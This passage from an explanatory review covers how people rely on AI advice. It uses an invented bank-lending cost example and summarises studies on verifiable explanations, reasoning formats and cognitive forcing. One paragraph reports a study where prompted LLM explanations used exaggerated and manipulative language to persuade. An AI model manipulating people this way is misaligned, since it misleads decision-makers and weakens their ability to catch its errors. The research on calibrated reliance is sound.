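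An invented example shows how the same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose the system's advice is wrong for 20 of every 100 files, a wrong decision costs £200 and staff time costs £1 a minute. Checking pays when it leads someone to correct bad advice, but it can also lead them to overturn good advice. The average gain per file from checking is

0.2 × (share of bad advice corrected) × £200 − 0.8 × (share of good advice overturned) × £200 − cost of time

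| Who checks | Minutes | Bad advice corrected | Good advice overturned | Gain per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with the advice alone | 12 | 50% | 5% | £0 |
| Officer with the chart | 5 | 50% | 5% | £7 |
| Analyst with the chart | 15 | 30% | 10% | −£19 |
| Analyst with the chart and notes on lending | 10 | 40% | 5% | −£2 |

The chart makes checking worthwhile for the officer because it saves her seven minutes. She sees that the missed payment took off five points and knows which record would show whether it was a clerical error. The analyst has the same chart but first has to find out what a missed payment usually means. In 100 files, he would correct six bad recommendations and overturn eight good ones, so his checks would do harm even if they took no time.

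Notes on lending bring the analyst close to breaking even. If a wrong decision cost £400 instead of £200, he would gain £6 per file by checking with the notes but lose £23 per file by checking without them. More costly errors are a reason to check only for someone who corrects more errors than they introduce.

The quality of the advice also matters. If it were wrong for only five files in 100, even the officer with the chart would lose about £9.50 per file by checking every one. She would then be sensible to accept the advice, although researchers would still count each bad recommendation she accepted as overreliance.

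Fok and Weld object to that way of counting because it depends on hindsight. Two loan applicants can be identical on paper and get the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or the human, given what could be known at the time.

The maze experiments support what the example says about time and stakes. They don't support what it says about knowledge, because Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task that needs no expertise. Senoner and colleagues' study of factory workers comes closer to testing the role of knowledge, since the workers knew what a faulty part looks like and did better once a heat map showed them where to look. But no experiment described here has measured how much faster an expert can check an explanation than a novice.

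### Checking the answer or checking the reasons

Fok and Weld go further and argue that an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, checking a proposed route through a maze is faster than solving the maze. Similarly, if an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer.

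Most explanations of AI advice describe how the system reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. An AI that calls a film review positive might highlight praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. The user has to read the whole review to find out, so the highlighting saves no work.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three cases, people did as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and independent judges who had not seen the results might have classified some explanations differently.

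Checking the reasons can still expose a serious fault. A doctor has good reason to doubt a lung cancer diagnosis if the system highlights a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld point out that an AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason, or right for a bad one. If the bank's chart showed that an applicant had lost points for her postcode, the officer might reject the advice to refuse the loan, and the applicant might then default. Even when the officer is right to ignore the advice, the officer has to assess the file from scratch.

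Some questions also require the reader to check more than one answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three usable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A line to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader would still have to measure the other two routes. They predict, but did not test, that lines to all three exits would help. Similarly, an explanation of why the bank should lend £5,000 would have to cover £3,000 and £8,000 as well.

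Guo and colleagues argue that explanations can help people even when they can't verify the AI's answer. This matters in lending, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will repay. A warning that the system often misjudges self-employed applicants doesn't show whether it is wrong about the next one, but it could prompt a loan officer to make better use of what she knows about that kind of business. Whether she benefits then depends on whether she has that knowledge.

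Fok and Weld consider verification more important than faithfulness for a single decision. A route the AI worked out after choosing the exit would be as easy to check as one it used to make the choice. Their view applies only when the explanation contains enough information to settle the answer. If the officer is inspecting the system's reasons for signs of a fault, an unfaithful explanation could hide it.

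### When fluent reasons persuade

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, and designers can make those reasons more or less persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used different prompts to vary how persuasive the explanations were, and text analysis confirmed that they differed. The most persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

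Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 students tried to identify the missing panel in visual patterns. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy.

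In a second experiment, 100 students solved ten such puzzles, with 20 students in each of five groups. Four groups had help from an AI that was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. The researchers counted how often students rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. Students who saw explanations written by a language model did this in 13 of 80 opportunities (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer.

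This comparison suggests that fluent explanations make mistakes harder to notice, but the evidence is weak. The differences in recovery across the four groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. Students given the explanations accepted more of the good advice (84.2% compared with 75.8%), so overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

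A third experiment had almost the opposite result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with an AI that got six of them right.

| Help | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
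| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept good advice and reject bad advice, and only the students who received them beat the AI's 60% accuracy. Every group had AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether these students also did better than they would have alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one set is probably a copying error, although the percentages are consistent.

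Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the question, but has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations work when they make answers easy to check. But the two experiments also used different AI systems, and on the logic questions the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

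Even with the best explanations, students failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. The students all studied science or technology, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people with less education or more expertise would respond.

### Formats people like and formats that help

People choosing between explanations can't easily tell which one will help them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people a language model's solutions to arithmetic, factual or logic problems, written in six formats. Some solutions were correct, and the researchers had planted a single error in each of the others. The table covers four of the formats.

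| Format | Chosen as favourite | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence of steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plain steps were best for checking. If 20 of 100 solutions contained an error, people using plain steps would locate about 19 of the errors and wrongly object to about six correct solutions. People given a plan first would locate about 11 errors and wrongly object to 15 correct solutions. In the bank example, that many false alarms would make checking a bad idea.

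Nearly as many people preferred the plain steps (11) as the plan (13). The mismatch is clearer for the series of smaller problems, which got the most votes as the best format for critical evaluation but produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in the error test, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 answers. The formats also differed in length and wording, which may account for some of the gaps.

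In a gradual explanation, announcing a plan or dividing the problem into parts can make the explanation look well organised without making a wrong step easier to see. People who saw the plain sequence also rated it the easiest to understand, so here ratings of understanding favoured the better format even though overall preference did not.

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand but seemed to make more accurate decisions with them. The evidence for that gain in accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the planned analysis, the gain had a p-value of 0.0149, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set to account for multiple tests. Direct comparisons between the types of help found no significant differences.

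The stronger result (p = 0.0015) comes from an analysis the researchers added later, which also considered whether the AI was right. It suggests that most of the benefit came when the AI was wrong, with little or none when it was right. This would be the most useful kind of help, because people would be catching mistakes. A counterfactual could have this effect by drawing attention to how small a change would reverse the advice. But the pattern was found after the fact, among people with little experience of lending, and a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

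### Making people think first

Designers can also try to change how people use an explanation without changing its content. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think for themselves. For example, a system can have people decide before it shows its advice, or make them wait to see it.

In their experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework, cognitive forcing makes accepting the advice take more effort, whereas the drawn routes in the maze experiments made checking easier.

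Cognitive forcing may also lead people to reject more good advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note happened in the meal experiment. Suppose it leads the bank's officers to reject four more bad recommendations in every 100 files, but also four more good ones. Overreliance would fall, but the officers would make no more correct decisions than before, and each file would take longer.

People also tended to dislike and distrust the designs they performed best with, so a bank that let its staff choose the design would probably lose the benefit. In a study of university students, Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer when it disagreed. Asking for a decision first may therefore make people defend it and resist the AI's advice, whether that advice is good or bad.

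In *To Trust or to Think*, people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition, benefited more than others. Cau and Spano found no effect of this trait on accuracy in their loan experiment. However, they showed the advice immediately and used no cognitive forcing, so the two results do not directly conflict.

A bank could limit the drawbacks of forcing a second look by requiring one only in doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. Students achieved 60.5% with the probabilities. The researchers calculated the higher figure afterwards from the same students' answers, so it shows what might be possible rather than a tested result.

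Such a rule depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In the eight loans that Cau and Spano chose for their main test, the AI was right about two of the four where it was confident and three of the four where it was not. People still followed its advice more often when it was confident. Giving a second look only to the loans where the AI was not confident would have missed two of its three mistakes.

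More time to think doesn't replace knowledge either. If the bank's analyst had to decide before seeing the advice, he would spend longer with the file but still wouldn't know whether £12,000 was an alarming amount to owe. Explanations that anticipate a likely mistake can at least give people an alternative to consider.
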